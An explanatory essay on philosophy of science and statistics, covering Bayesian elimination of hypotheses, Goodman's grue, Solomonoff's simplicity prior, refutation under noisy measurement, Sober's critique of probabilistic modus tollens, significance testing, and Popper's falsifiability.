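Elimination can proceed as fast as possible without ever helping to predict. Alamino's toy universe has sixteen rules and four experiments, so with equal weights the predictor can make at most log₂(16) = 4 mistakes. Each experiment eliminates exactly half of the surviving rules. After any three experiments, two rules remain, and they disagree about the fourth. The predictor has only a one in two chance of getting the fourth right, and it could be wrong all four times. Hutter uses a list of this kind, containing every sequence of n binary digits, to prove that no predictor can guarantee fewer than n mistakes.

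### Rivals that agree with all the data so far

For any deterministic hypothesis H that fits the data so far, there is a rival that makes the same predictions until tomorrow and different ones afterwards. Both give the data a likelihood of 1, so the odds between them are still their prior odds. Tomorrow's test will eliminate at least one of them, but another rival agrees with H until the day after tomorrow, and so on without end.

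The even half of the raven prior behaves like a collection of such patched rivals. Under an even spread, the probability that the first non-black raven is number T is 1/T − 1/(T + 1). Suppose an observer instead gives half of the prior to the law and divides the other half, in these proportions, among hypotheses of the form "the first exception is raven number T". Each black raven eliminates one rival, and the rivals left after n black ravens have a total prior weight of 1/2 × 1/(n + 1). The law's posterior is again (n + 1)/(n + 2). It approaches 1 because the rivals' total weight is finite, so the weight on exceptions after raven n must shrink towards zero as n grows.

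A patched hypothesis can gain in the same way if its prior is high enough. Someone who gives a prior of 0.9 to "the first 100 ravens are black and the rest are white", and 0.1 to "all ravens are black", will still be 90 percent confident after 100 black ravens that the next one will be white, despite having obeyed the laws of probability and conditionalized correctly.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave this problem its best-known form, the "new riddle of induction", in 1955. In the version in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), an object is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds observed so far have been both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue.

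Goodman argued that whether a word seems artificial depends on which words one starts with. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition refers to what people have observed. "Bleen" means blue and already observed, or green and not yet observed. A speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would have to define "green" as grue and already observed, or bleen and not yet observed, so "green" would seem artificial to that speaker.

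### A prior that favours short programs

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed settling such cases by giving simpler hypotheses more weight, with simplicity measured by the length of a computer program. Rathmanner and Hutter explain the idea by eliminating deterministic hypotheses. They treat every string of ℓ binary digits, for some large ℓ, as a program that makes a computer print a fixed sequence. They give each program the same prior, 2^−ℓ, and eliminate those whose output does not begin with the observed data.

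This procedure gives every ℓ-digit string the same prior, 2^−ℓ, yet it favours short programs. If a program uses only its first k digits, the remaining ℓ − k can be anything, so 2^(ℓ−k) of the strings are versions of the same program. Together they have a prior of 2^(ℓ−k) × 2^−ℓ = 2^−k, so each extra digit a program needs halves its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as combining two principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the data and William of Ockham's preference for the simplest.

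A patch makes a program longer. Neth compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In Python, the first takes two lines, and the second also needs a counter. If the patch adds 20 binary digits, the unpatched program starts with about a million times as much weight as the patched one (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and it keeps that advantage as long as both fit the data.

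Under Solomonoff's prior, if the shortest program for a sequence has k binary digits, then w is at least 2^−k, so the limit on mistakes, log₂(1/w), is at most k. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, say that a predictor using this prior makes at most k mistakes on a deterministic binary sequence.

A program that switches after exactly 1,000,000 ones is shorter than one that switches after 982,093, because the first number is easier to describe. The odd result is that the prior makes an exception more probable after a million black ravens than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers turn up more often in nature and technology.

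### The objection that simplicity depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth points out that in a "gruesome" language, whose basic operations suit grue-like patterns, the program for some zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for zeros alone, so Solomonoff's prior for that language favours the patched hypothesis. Goodman's argument about "green" and "grue" applies to programs as well as to words.

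Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for any sequence, however complicated, some language makes its program as short as possible. They regard such languages as contrived, and suggest calling a language natural if it has a short translator in some agreed reference language. However, they admit that nobody agrees on the reference language, and that looking for the most natural one would be circular.

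Defenders of the prior also reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. If a c-digit translator can turn programs in one language into programs in another, the shortest program for a sequence is at most c digits longer in the second language than in the first, so changing languages raises the limit on mistakes by at most c. But c can be large. Leike and Hutter note that if a language has no program for the sequence shorter than m digits, the limit guarantees nothing about the first m predictions. The riddle about emeralds concerns the next prediction, so eventual agreement between languages does not answer it.

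Neth also points out that no program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Anyone who uses it must therefore approximate it, and approximations based on different languages do not always converge. Neth argues that defenders of the prior can appeal to eventual agreement or to practical usefulness, but not to both.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the problem of computability to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can build a sequence of binary digits that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program computes the predictor's probabilities for the next digit and chooses a digit with a probability of at most 1/2. If the predictor works by Bayesian elimination, each digit removes at least half of the surviving weight, and by the halving argument a hypothesis with a positive prior can survive only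 finitely many halvings. The predictor must therefore have given this computable sequence a prior of zero.

Solomonoff's prior escapes Putnam's construction only because no computer can calculate it. Sterkenburg observes that even then, restricting the list to computable hypotheses is an assumption about the world, and it is hard to assess. On what Sterkenburg calls the establishment Bayesian view, every prior expresses assumptions of this kind, such as a preference for green over grue, and no argument can justify them absolutely.

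## What changes when measurements are noisy?

With noisy records, a deterministic theory gives a contradicting record a small likelihood instead of zero. A wrong prediction then lowers the theory's probability without eliminating it, and later correct predictions can restore it.

### Records that are sometimes flipped

Suppose that a theory predicts the results of a series of yes-or-no tests, and that the recording device enters the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. The noise model for a record d and a true outcome a is then

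P(d | a) = (1 − e) × δ(d, a) + e × (1 − δ(d, a)).

The theory assigns probability 1 to each true outcome it predicts, so under it a matching record has a likelihood of 1 − e and a mismatch has a likelihood of e. Under the rival theory, each true outcome is the toss of a fair coin. Reversing a random fraction e of the results leaves heads and tails equally likely, so every record has a probability of 1/2 under the rival, whatever e is.

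The Bayes factor is the likelihood of the data under one hypothesis divided by their likelihood under another. After 20 matches and one mismatch, the Bayes factor for the theory over the coin is

(1 − e)²⁰ × e / (1/2)²¹ = 2²¹ × e × (1 − e)²⁰.

| Error rate e | Bayes factor for the theory |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/21 | 37,600 |
| 0.01 | 17,200 |
| 0.001 | 2,060 |
| One in a million | 2.1 |
| 2⁻²¹, about one in 2.1 million | 1 |
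| One in a billion | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 |

At e = 1/2 the records are pure noise and favour neither hypothesis. The factor is highest at e = 1/21, where the error rate equals the observed share of mismatches. Below that rate, a more reliable device makes the same mismatch more damaging to the theory, because a recording error becomes a less plausible explanation. Someone who starts with equal priors ends up 99.99 percent confident in the theory if e is 0.01, but only 0.2 percent confident if e is one in a billion.

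### Tiny noise and no noise

Each match multiplies the odds on the theory by 2(1 − e), which is just under 2, and each mismatch multiplies them by 2e. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic takes base-2 logarithms of such factors so that the effects of independent tests can be added. On this scale, a match adds almost one unit. A mismatch subtracts 5.6 units if e is 0.01, 28.9 units if e is one in a billion, and infinitely many if e is zero. It therefore takes six matches to make up for a mismatch in the first case and 29 in the second.

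This is why the break-even error rate is close to 2⁻²¹. With n matches and one mismatch, it is about 2^−(n+1), so every further match halves it. After 100 matches and one mismatch, the theory would still be ahead of the coin even with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. For any positive error rate, however small, a long enough run of matches can outweigh a mismatch.

For a fixed set of records, the Bayes factor falls smoothly to zero as the error rate e does. Immediately after the mismatch, someone who puts the error rate at one in a billion and someone who puts it at zero have nearly the same opinion of the theory. Their opinions diverge if the theory's predictions then start matching again. The first person's Bayes factor is back above 1 after nine more matches and reaches about 2,200 after twenty, while the second person's stays at zero.

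Noisy measurements still refute a false theory, but this takes a series of tests. If the coin hypothesis is true and e is 0.01, half the records will be mismatches, and each test will move the logarithm by an average of 2.3 units against the theory. Ten tests typically produce odds of about 10 million to one against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves one theorem for tests with a possible outcome that the false hypothesis forbids, and another for tests in which the false hypothesis allows every outcome that the true one does. In the first case, if the true hypothesis gives the forbidden outcomes a probability of at least δ in each of m independent tests, the false one gets a likelihood of exactly zero with probability at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 0.1 and 19 tests, that is 0.865. For example, a single observed proton decay would refute the theory that protons never decay.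 In the second case, given enough tests, the ratio of the false hypothesis's likelihood to the true one's will very probably fall below any chosen positive number, but it does not reach zero. The proton example falls under the second theorem if the detector occasionally mistakes a stray particle for a decaying proton.

The entry calls the second kind of result strong refutation, as opposed to absolute refutation. In its example, a coin lands heads 72 times in 100 tosses. The Bayes factor for a fair coin over one with a 3/4 chance of heads is 0.000056, which is strong evidence against fairness. But each further tail would double this factor, and fifteen tails in a row would raise it above 1, favoring the fair coin.

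### Gaussian errors

Many measurements give a number on a scale, and the usual noise model for them is the normal or Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve. Its standard deviation s measures the typical size of an error. If a theory's prediction misses the reading by a distance D, the probability density of that reading under the theory is

[1 / (s√(2π))] × exp(−D² / 2s²).

A rival that predicted the reading exactly has D = 0, so its density is the factor in square brackets. That factor cancels when we divide the theory's density by the rival's, so the theory's miss of D multiplies its odds against this rival by exp(−D² / 2s²).

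The table also includes a vaguer rival that spreads its probability evenly over a range 100 standard deviations wide, so it gives readings well inside that range a density of 1/(100s).

| Size of miss | Factor against a rival that hit exactly | Factor against the vague rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.61 | 24 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.011 | 0.44 |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.0000037 | 0.00015 |

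A measurement one standard deviation from the theory's prediction is weak evidence against the theory, even compared with a rival that predicted the measured value exactly. Compared with the vague rival, the same measurement is good evidence for the theory. A measurement favors the vague rival only when it is more than about 2.7 standard deviations from the theory's prediction.

For a fixed miss of one millimetre, the factor in the middle column shrinks as the instrument improves. It is 0.61 when s is 1 millimetre, 0.0000037 when s is 0.2 millimetres, and about 2 × 10⁻²² when s is 0.1 millimetres. As s approaches zero, the factor approaches zero for any miss but stays at 1 for a perfect hit. Its limit is therefore the Kronecker delta δ(d, f(x)), the likelihood for noiseless data.

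Over a long series, it is unfair to compare a theory with a rival that matches every reading exactly, because even the true theory misses a typical reading by about one standard deviation, s. Over 20 readings, its squared misses add up to about 20 in units of s², so the combined factor for the true theory relative to that rival is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A hypothesis that matched all 20 readings exactly would have fitted the instrument's errors as well as the facts. Anyone can construct such a hypothesis after seeing the data, as with the patched rivals in the ravens example, so it deserves a correspondingly small prior.

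### Errors with a known limit

The normal curve never reaches zero, so no reading eliminates a theory with Gaussian errors. The statistician Briggs points out in *Class 45* that a normal model gives every interval a positive probability. For example, a normal model of students' grade averages gives some probability to averages below zero, which cannot occur.

Suppose the instrument is never off by more than b. A reading further than b from a theory's prediction then has a likelihood of zero under that theory, so a single reading can again refute it. If b is 1 millimetre and the theory predicted 50 millimetres, a reading of 51.2 millimetres refutes it. If all errors up to b are also equally probable, the reading has the same density, 1/(2b), under every surviving theory, so their relative odds do not change. The calculation is then the same as for noiseless data, except that a theory survives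 if its prediction is within b of the reading, even if the two do not match exactly.

In *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, Kelly and Genin distinguish data that are inexact but infallible from data that are stochastic, meaning that random causes of error affect them. A deterministic theory that conflicts with inexact but infallible data must be false, whereas every sample of stochastic data is logically compatible with every stochastic hypothesis.

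In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) represent infallible measurement as a series of ever narrower intervals, each containing the true value. The interval at stage n is 1/2ⁿ wide. If a theory's prediction is wrong by 0.1, the interval at stage 4 is only 0.0625 wide, too narrow to contain both the prediction and the truth, so the theory is refuted by then at the latest. A correct prediction is never proved in this way, because every interval around the true value also contains other values.

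Kelly and Genin hold that all real-valued observations are stochastic. If so, a strict limit on an instrument's errors is an idealisation. If the error exceeds the limit b even once in a billion readings, a reading can no longer eliminate any theory, and the arithmetic of flipped records applies.

Ordinary predictions often don't specify which kind of error they allow. Briggs gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be 70°F. Since nobody takes this to mean exactly 70, he reads it as giving 70 a good chance and nearby temperatures smaller ones. On that reading, no temperature falsifies the forecast. The forecast could also mean "between 69.5 and 70.5", in which case a high of 75 would refute it.

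### Why improbable data do not refute

Hardly any real measurement has a likelihood of exactly zero, and a very small likelihood does not refute a hypothesis the way zero does, because true hypotheses routinely give tiny probabilities to what happens. If you toss a fair coin 100 times and write down the results in order, every possible sequence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, under the true hypothesis that the coin is fair. A rule that rejected hypotheses for giving the data so small a probability would reject the true one every time.

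The philosopher Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, argues from cases like this that modus tollens has no probabilistic version, although modus ponens does. If Y is very probable given X, and a person learns X and nothing else, then conditionalization makes Y very probable. Conditionalization does not similarly justify inferring that a hypothesis is probably false because it made the observed result improbable. In Sober's simplest counterexample, someone draws a card at random from a normal deck and gets the seven of hearts. The probability of not drawing that card was 51/52, but the person should not conclude that the deck is probably abnormal.

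Lowering the threshold does not help, because probabilities shrink as data accumulate. Sober imagines 3,800 spins of a roulette wheel on which double zero has a probability of 1/38. Suppose double zero comes up 100 times, exactly as often as one would expect. The probability of that particular sequence is

(1/38)¹⁰⁰ × (37/38)³⁷⁰⁰,

which is less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Any theory that makes good but uncertain predictions about many independent events will give a tiny probability to all of them together.

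Sober argues that we must evaluate theories on all the evidence, including the exact sequence, so it is not enough that the theory made an *approximate* result, something near 100 double zeros, highly probable. The example also shows that a likelihood depends on how finely one describes the data. The probability of getting exactly 100 double zeros, in any order, is about 4 percent. This dependence does not affect a comparison with a rival that also treats the spins as independent, with a constant chance of double zero, because the number of possible orders is a factor in both likelihoods and cancels.

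An observation that is improbable under a hypothesis can still support it, if the observation is even less probable under the alternatives. Sober illustrates this with an example from the statistician Richard Royall. A valet fetches one of two urns, the first with 2 percent white balls and the second with 0.0001 percent. Drawing a white ball is improbable from either urn, but it is 20,000 times more probable from the first, so it strongly supports the hypothesis that the valet fetched the first urn.

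One can repair the weaker modus tollens by adding a premise that is unnecessary when the likelihood is zero. If P(H) is no greater than P(O), where O is the observation, Bayes' theorem implies that the posterior cannot exceed P(O | H), so a small likelihood guarantees a small posterior. But Sober notes that whether this condition holds depends on how probable O is if H is false. If H has a prior of 1/2 and gives O a probability of 0.01, the condition holds only if O has a probability of at least 0.99 when H is false.

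Sober describes this as a radical discontinuity between the deductive and the probabilistic argument. This is consistent with the table of error rates, where the posterior falls smoothly towards zero as e shrinks, because the table compares the theory with only one rival, the fair coin. An argument that mentions only the theory must hold for every possible rival and every prior below 1. Only a likelihood of zero meets that requirement, because for any positive likelihood, however small, some rival gives the data a smaller one.

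In the paper, Sober criticizes the biochemist Michael Behe, who argued that evolution makes certain complex biochemical systems very improbable and concluded that an intelligent agent designed them. Behe's argument would work if evolutionary theory implied that such systems *cannot* exist. If it implies only that they are improbable, the argument also requires knowing their probability under the design hypothesis. Sober contends that nobody knows this probability, because nobody knows what such a designer would want to build. He finds the same mistake on the other side of the debate, where the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed rejecting any theory on which the chance of life arising on Earth was below 1 in 100 billion billion.

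### The reply from significance testing

Scientists nevertheless often reject hypotheses because of improbable data. The statistician Ronald Fisher's significance test does this using the p-value, which is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result *at least as extreme* as the one observed. For 72 heads in 100 tosses, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin gives a number of heads at least 22 away from 50, which is about 1 in 80,000. A sequence with 50 heads is just as improbable as any other single sequence, but its p-value is 1, so the test does not reject the fair coin merely because the exact sequence was improbable.

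Fisher justified rejection with the disjunction that either an exceptionally rare event has occurred or the theory is false. Sober accepts the disjunction but denies that it amounts to evidence against the theory. *A logical framework for data-driven reasoning* (2024) argues that a significance test's conclusion rests on Fisher's disjunction, not modus tollens, and that the disjunction relies on the assumption that events of small probability normally do not happen.

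Some statisticians think that the resemblance to modus tollens is close enough. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) quotes Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, who regard an extreme p-value as a sign that the data violate, or nearly violate, regularities that the model implies. But it is hard to say which improbable events should count as violations. Karl Popper thought that scientists had to settle this by a methodological decision, and the 2022 paper explains why no one decision is the obvious choice. Many different sets of results are improbable under the hypothesis, and choosing different sets can lead to conflicting conclusions on every sample. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed choosing the set that is most probable if the hypothesis is false, but usually no single set is best against every alternative. For example, a large number of heads is the best sign that a coin is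 biased towards heads, but it is no sign of a bias towards tails.

Kelly and Genin defend statistical refutation by proposing to call a procedure deductive if its chance of error is guaranteed to be low. A desktop calculator has a small chance of returning a wrong sum, yet people treat its answers as deductions. By this standard, a significance test refutes deductively if it rejects a true hypothesis at most 1 percent of the time and its chance of rejecting a false hypothesis approaches 1 as the sample grows.

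The second condition is essential, as Royall's urns show. Suppose we reject the 2 percent urn if one draw gives a white ball. When the valet has brought that urn, this test wrongly rejects it only 2 percent of the time. But if he is equally likely to bring either urn, more than 99.99 percent of the test's rejections are mistakes, because white balls almost never come from the other urn. A much better test is to draw 200 balls, replacing each one, and reject the 2 percent urn if none is white. This test rejects the 2 percent urn 1.8 percent of the time when he has brought it, and more than 99.9 percent of the time when he has brought the other. We can tell that the second test is better only if we know what the other urn contains, so on this point defending significance testing means accepting Sober's requirement.

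One advantage of significance tests over a comparison of two likelihoods is that they can reject both hypotheses. Suppose again that the theory has 20 matches and one mismatch, and that e is one in a million. The Bayes factor favours the theory over the coin by about 2 to 1. But the probability of any mismatch in 21 records is only 0.00002 if the theory is true, and the probability of at least 20 matches is only 0.00001 if the coin hypothesis is true. A tester would suspect that both hypotheses are wrong, perhaps because the device makes more errors than its makers claim. This problem does not show up in the Bayes factor, which only measures how well the two hypotheses predict the data relative to each other.

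### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Briggs holds that an observation falsifies a probabilistic theory only if the theory gave it a probability of exactly zero. This rule works for coins and cards, but not for a smooth distribution on a continuous scale, which gives every exact value probability zero, including the one that occurs. Sober therefore equates zero probability with impossibility only when the set of possibilities is finite.

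One solution is to treat each reading as a small interval, since no instrument delivers infinitely many digits. Genin and Kelly point out that a reading can verify that a value lies inside some open interval, but no finite string of decimals (0.50, 0.500, 0.5000) can verify that it is exactly one half. The interval's probability under each hypothesis is roughly the density times the width. The width cancels in the Bayes factor, which is why the Gaussian calculation could use densities.

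If a display rounds correctly, a single digit that differs from a deterministic theory's prediction still eliminates the theory, and matching more digits is stronger evidence for it. Against a rival that spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 100, a match to one decimal place multiplies the theory's odds by 1,000, and a match to two places multiplies them by 10,000.

The other solution is to keep exact values and replace the Kronecker delta with the Dirac delta. As s shrinks, the normal curve around a prediction becomes narrower and taller, while the area under it remains 1. The limit is the Dirac delta, which is zero everywhere except at the predicted value but still has area 1. No ordinary function has both properties, and the Dirac delta has a definite meaning only inside an integral.

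The Kronecker and Dirac deltas agree when the prediction is wrong. Any sufficiently small interval around the reading has probability zero under the theory and a positive probability under the smooth rival, so the Bayes factor is zero. The deltas differ when the prediction is correct, because the Kronecker delta equals 1 and the Dirac delta has no finite value. The ratio of the Dirac delta to a rival's density is infinite, so one exact match would establish the theory over every rival with a smooth distribution. The trend from 1,000 to 10,000 leads to this result if the digits never end, and the result is a reason to distrust the idealisation.

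The rule for countable cases, that survivors keep their prior odds, can fail when a theory has a continuously adjustable constant. Suppose that a theory has one constant θ, with a prior spread evenly between 0 and 1. The predicted reading rises steadily from 0 to 100 as θ goes from 0 to 0.2, then falls steadily back to 0 as θ goes from 0.2 to 1. A noiseless reading of exactly 50 leaves two settings, θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.6. Their probabilities can be found by taking a narrow interval of readings around 50. The prediction changes four times as fast near 0.1 as near 0.6, so the range of settings that fits the interval is only a quarter as wide near 0.1. However narrow the interval, the odds are 1 to 4, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Applying the countable rule would wrongly give one half each, because it would treat the Dirac delta as if it were a Kronecker delta.

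Exact continuous data do occur in computation. Cockayne, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods*, consider how to estimate an integral from a function's values at a few points, which a computer supplies without measurement error. The functions that match those values exactly usually have a total prior probability of zero, so Bayes' theorem in its usual form would divide zero by zero. They instead use disintegration, which splits the prior into a family of distributions, one for each possible value of the data. Each distribution is confined to the functions that fit its value, and the average of the distributions, weighted by how probable the values are, is the prior. Such a family exists under mild conditions, and any two such families agree except on a set of data values with probability zero. The posterior for a single exact value therefore has meaning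 only as a member of the family, and depends on what other values the data could have taken.

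## How does this compare with Popper's falsifiability?

Karl Popper (1902–1994) also made refutation central to science, but he did so without Bayes' theorem, and he denied that evidence can make a theory probable. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls that when he was a young man in Vienna, the theories of Karl Marx and the psychologists Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler impressed his friends because they seemed to explain practically everything that happened in their fields. He came to see this as a weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how he contrasted psychoanalysis with Einstein's theory. Einstein's theory would have been false if the 1919 expeditions had found that starlight does not bend near the Sun, but Popper thought that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalysis.

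### Potential falsifiers

Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) defines this precisely using basic statements, which assert that an observable event is occurring in a particular region of space and time, such as "There is a raven in region k". In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a set of extracts from the same book, Popper (1959) counts every conceivable statement of this form as basic, even if it is false. A theory's potential falsifiers are the basic statements that are inconsistent with it, and a theory is falsifiable if it has at least one. The book's first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, gives the example "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which has no potential falsifiers, unlike "It will rain here tomorrow".

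A law has no observable consequences by itself. As Popper points out, "All swans are white" and "All swans are black" do not contradict each other, since both are true if there are no swans. To get a prediction p, we must add initial conditions r, and the potential falsifier is "r, and not p". For a deterministic hypothesis with the function f, the initial conditions are the test conditions x and the prediction is f(x), so its potential falsifiers are the statements that a test under conditions x had some outcome other than f(x). The hypothesis gives these outcomes probability zero. In Bayesian terms, then, a theory is falsifiable in Popper's sense if it gives zero likelihood to some possible observation, again assuming that the possible outcomes are countable.

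Popper's definition concerns only the theory, whereas Alamino's conditions concern a particular experiment and the theory's rivals. By those conditions, entering n = 1 into the number machine did not test rule A, even though rule A has potential falsifiers for that input.

### From falsifiability to falsification

Falsifiability is a matter of logic, but falsification also requires scientists to make decisions. They must first accept a basic statement that contradicts the theory. For Popper this is not enough, because "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". Scientists must also propose a modest hypothesis that describes a reproducible effect and contradicts the theory. Popper calls this a falsifying hypothesis, and it must survive tests of its own. For example, one report of a white raven at dusk would not falsify the law that all ravens are black, but the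 claim that white ravens nest in a certain valley could, once other observers had gone there and seen them.

In the Bayesian calculation, the first white raven is enough to refute the theory that all ravens are black, because the calculation assumes the data contain no errors. In practice, any single record might be wrong, and Popper's demand for reproducibility guards against such errors.

Accepting a basic statement is a decision. Scientists can test any such statement by deriving further statements from it, and Popper sees no natural end to this process, so they stop at statements that are easy to check and that they agree on. Seeing a white raven may cause someone to accept that it is there, but in his view a statement cannot be justified by experience, "no more than by thumping the table". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared the decision to a jury's verdict,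 which establishes a fact by agreement under fixed rules but which a court may later quash.

Popper accepts that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because one can always question the experiment. A falsification can therefore be revised, whereas a posterior of exactly zero stays at zero under any further updating. He proposes that scientists should not save a theory by questioning the experiment merely because logic permits it.

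### What the translation keeps and what Popper rejects

Popper built his criterion on an asymmetry: no number of observations can prove a universal law, but one can contradict it. Bayesian updating preserves this asymmetry, because a contradiction refutes the law immediately, while observations that agree with the law confirm it only gradually.

It also preserves the reward for risk. Popper wrote of laws of nature that "the more they prohibit the more they say". He compares the law that all planets move in circles with the law that all planets move in ellipses. Every circle is an ellipse, so the circle law prohibits everything that the ellipse law prohibits, and more. Suppose that some observations D have probability 1 under the circle law, 0.1 if the orbits are ellipses but not all circles, and 0.05 otherwise. With invented priors, the probabilities change like this:

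| Hypothesis | Before D | After D |
|---|---|---|
| All orbits are circles | 0.1 | 0.625 |
| All are ellipses, but not all are circles | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| All are ellipses, circles included | 0.4 | 0.8125 |
| Some orbit is not an ellipse | 0.6 | 0.1875 |

The circle law's probability rises more than sixfold, while the ellipse law's only doubles. The ellipse law is still the more probable of the two, and no evidence could make it less probable than the circle law, because the ellipse law is true whenever the circle law is. Popper concluded that scientists cannot be aiming at high probability, and that they prefer theories with more content, as long as these survive their tests. He called a theory that has survived severe tests "corroborated", and insisted that the degree of corroboration is not a probability.

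Bayesians can accept much of this. Popper is right that scientists cannot choose which theory to pursue by probability alone, since "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is more probable than any theory in physics. But Bayesians usually compare hypotheses that exclude one another, and the circle law easily beats the claim that the orbits are ellipses but not all circles.

Popper went further and denied that successful predictions make a theory even slightly more probable. According to *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, any inference from observed cases to a probable law needs a principle of induction. Justifying that principle by experience requires another principle, and so on without end. The alternative is to accept a principle that no experience supports. Bayesians who agree with Sterkenburg that every prior expresses assumptions take this alternative. They can still say what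 follows from their assumptions, but Popper's objection holds against anyone who thinks the data alone justify a posterior.

### Hypotheses about chance

The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, so by the zero-likelihood criterion it is not falsifiable. Popper reached the same conclusion. A hundred heads in a row would not contradict the hypothesis, because the hypothesis implies that such runs will occasionally occur in a long enough series. If they kept occurring, a defender could describe them as one rare event in an even longer series. Popper admitted that this looked fatal to his account, because physicists do test and reject statistical hypotheses.

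He also saw that, without some restriction, chance could explain anything. Suppose particles move at random. There is a tiny probability that they will all obey the law of gravity for a while. If the universe lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur, and someone could claim that we are living in one.

Popper's solution was a rule against explaining a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. The rule allows that improbable events happen. For example, the molecules in a small volume of gas may briefly gather in one part of it. But a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again at will, and so could not rule out a mistake in the observation. If physicists can reproduce a deviation from the predicted value, they should treat the hypothesis as falsified.

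This requires some threshold below which scientists neglect a probability, and Popper did not want to fix one. He argued that for very large numbers the choice of threshold hardly matters. Suppose that each of 10²⁰ molecules is equally likely to be in either half of a box. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the share in the left half should be within 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one half. With a threshold of one in a trillion, the margin grows only to 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An instrument accurate to one part in a billion cannot distinguish these margins, so any deviation it can detect counts against the hypothesis under either threshold.

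The choice of threshold matters much more in small samples. The 72 heads in 100 tosses had a p-value of about 1 in 80,000, which would falsify the hypothesis that the coin is fair at a threshold of one in a thousand but not at one in a million. The demand for reproducibility helps here. If another 100 tosses also gave 72 heads, the p-value for all 200 would be below one in a billion, and the hypothesis would be falsified at either threshold.

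### Is the probability of every universal law zero?

Popper also argued that, in an infinite universe, every universal law has a prior probability of zero. If so, by Bayes' theorem its posterior is also zero, whatever the evidence. A contradiction could still refute the law by modus tollens, but it could not lower the law's probability, which would already be zero.

His main argument treats a law as an endless list of claims: the first raven is black, the second raven is black, and so on. Suppose each claim has the same probability p, below 1, and the claims are independent, so learning the colour of some ravens does not change the probabilities for others. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then pⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. Even if p is 0.999, the probability for 10,000 ravens is 0.000045.

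One reply is that an infinite product of numbers below 1 need not be zero. Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, mentions the factors 1 − 1/n², starting from n = 2:

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

The product of the factors up to n is (n + 1)/(2n), which approaches 1/2. Popper's conclusion therefore requires more than an infinite number of ravens. This example does not refute his argument as he stated it, because he assumed equal factors, and an infinite product of equal factors below 1 is zero.

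The same factors arise from the prior that puts half its weight on the law that all ravens are black and spreads the rest evenly. Under that prior, the probability that the first raven is black is 3/4. The probability for the next raven is 8/9 after one black raven and 15/16 after two, and the product of all these factors is 1/2, the prior probability of the law. Before any observations, each raven has the same probability of being black, 3/4, as Popper assumed. His argument also needs the ravens to be independent, and the prior violates only that assumption, because each black raven raises the probability that the next is black.

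Popper defended independence by saying that any other assumption would posit something like a causal connection between the ravens, which is a claim about the world and not a truth of logic. This is a good reason to deny that logic requires a positive prior for the law, but not to think that logic requires a prior of zero. Assuming independence is hardly neutral, since it means being certain in advance that observing a million black ravens would teach us nothing about the next one. With p = 1/2, independence gives every sequence of colours the same probability, as in Alamino's toy universe, where three results give no information about the fourth. *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws* also argues that two of the three assumptions behind Popper's argument are open to challenge.

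Popper offered another proof, based on a result of the Bayesian physicist Harold Jeffreys. If a law has a positive prior and its predictions keep succeeding, the probability of the next success must approach 1, because otherwise the law's own probability would eventually exceed 1. Popper thought this led to a paradox. For any test n, there is another law that agrees with the first on all earlier tests and predicts the opposite outcome on test n. He applied Jeffreys's result to both laws and concluded that an outcome and its opposite would both have a probability close to 1.

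Whiting replies that the two probabilities are conditional on different hypotheses, so they can both be high. This does not answer Popper, whose formula is conditional only on the earlier results. A better reply is that each n has a different rival law. These laws are like the patched rivals in the raven example, whose priors must shrink towards zero as the switch comes later. For large n, the original law is therefore far more probable than the one that switches at test n, and only the original law's prediction has a probability close to 1.

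Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch had proposed listing laws in order of simplicity, with fewer adjustable constants first, and giving higher probabilities to laws nearer the top. Popper objected that any such order would place some law above another that is provably more probable. For example, the circle law has fewer constants than the ellipse law but cannot be more probable, because every circle is an ellipse. This particular conflict disappears if the laws on the list exclude one another, so that the ellipse law covers only ellipses that are not circles.

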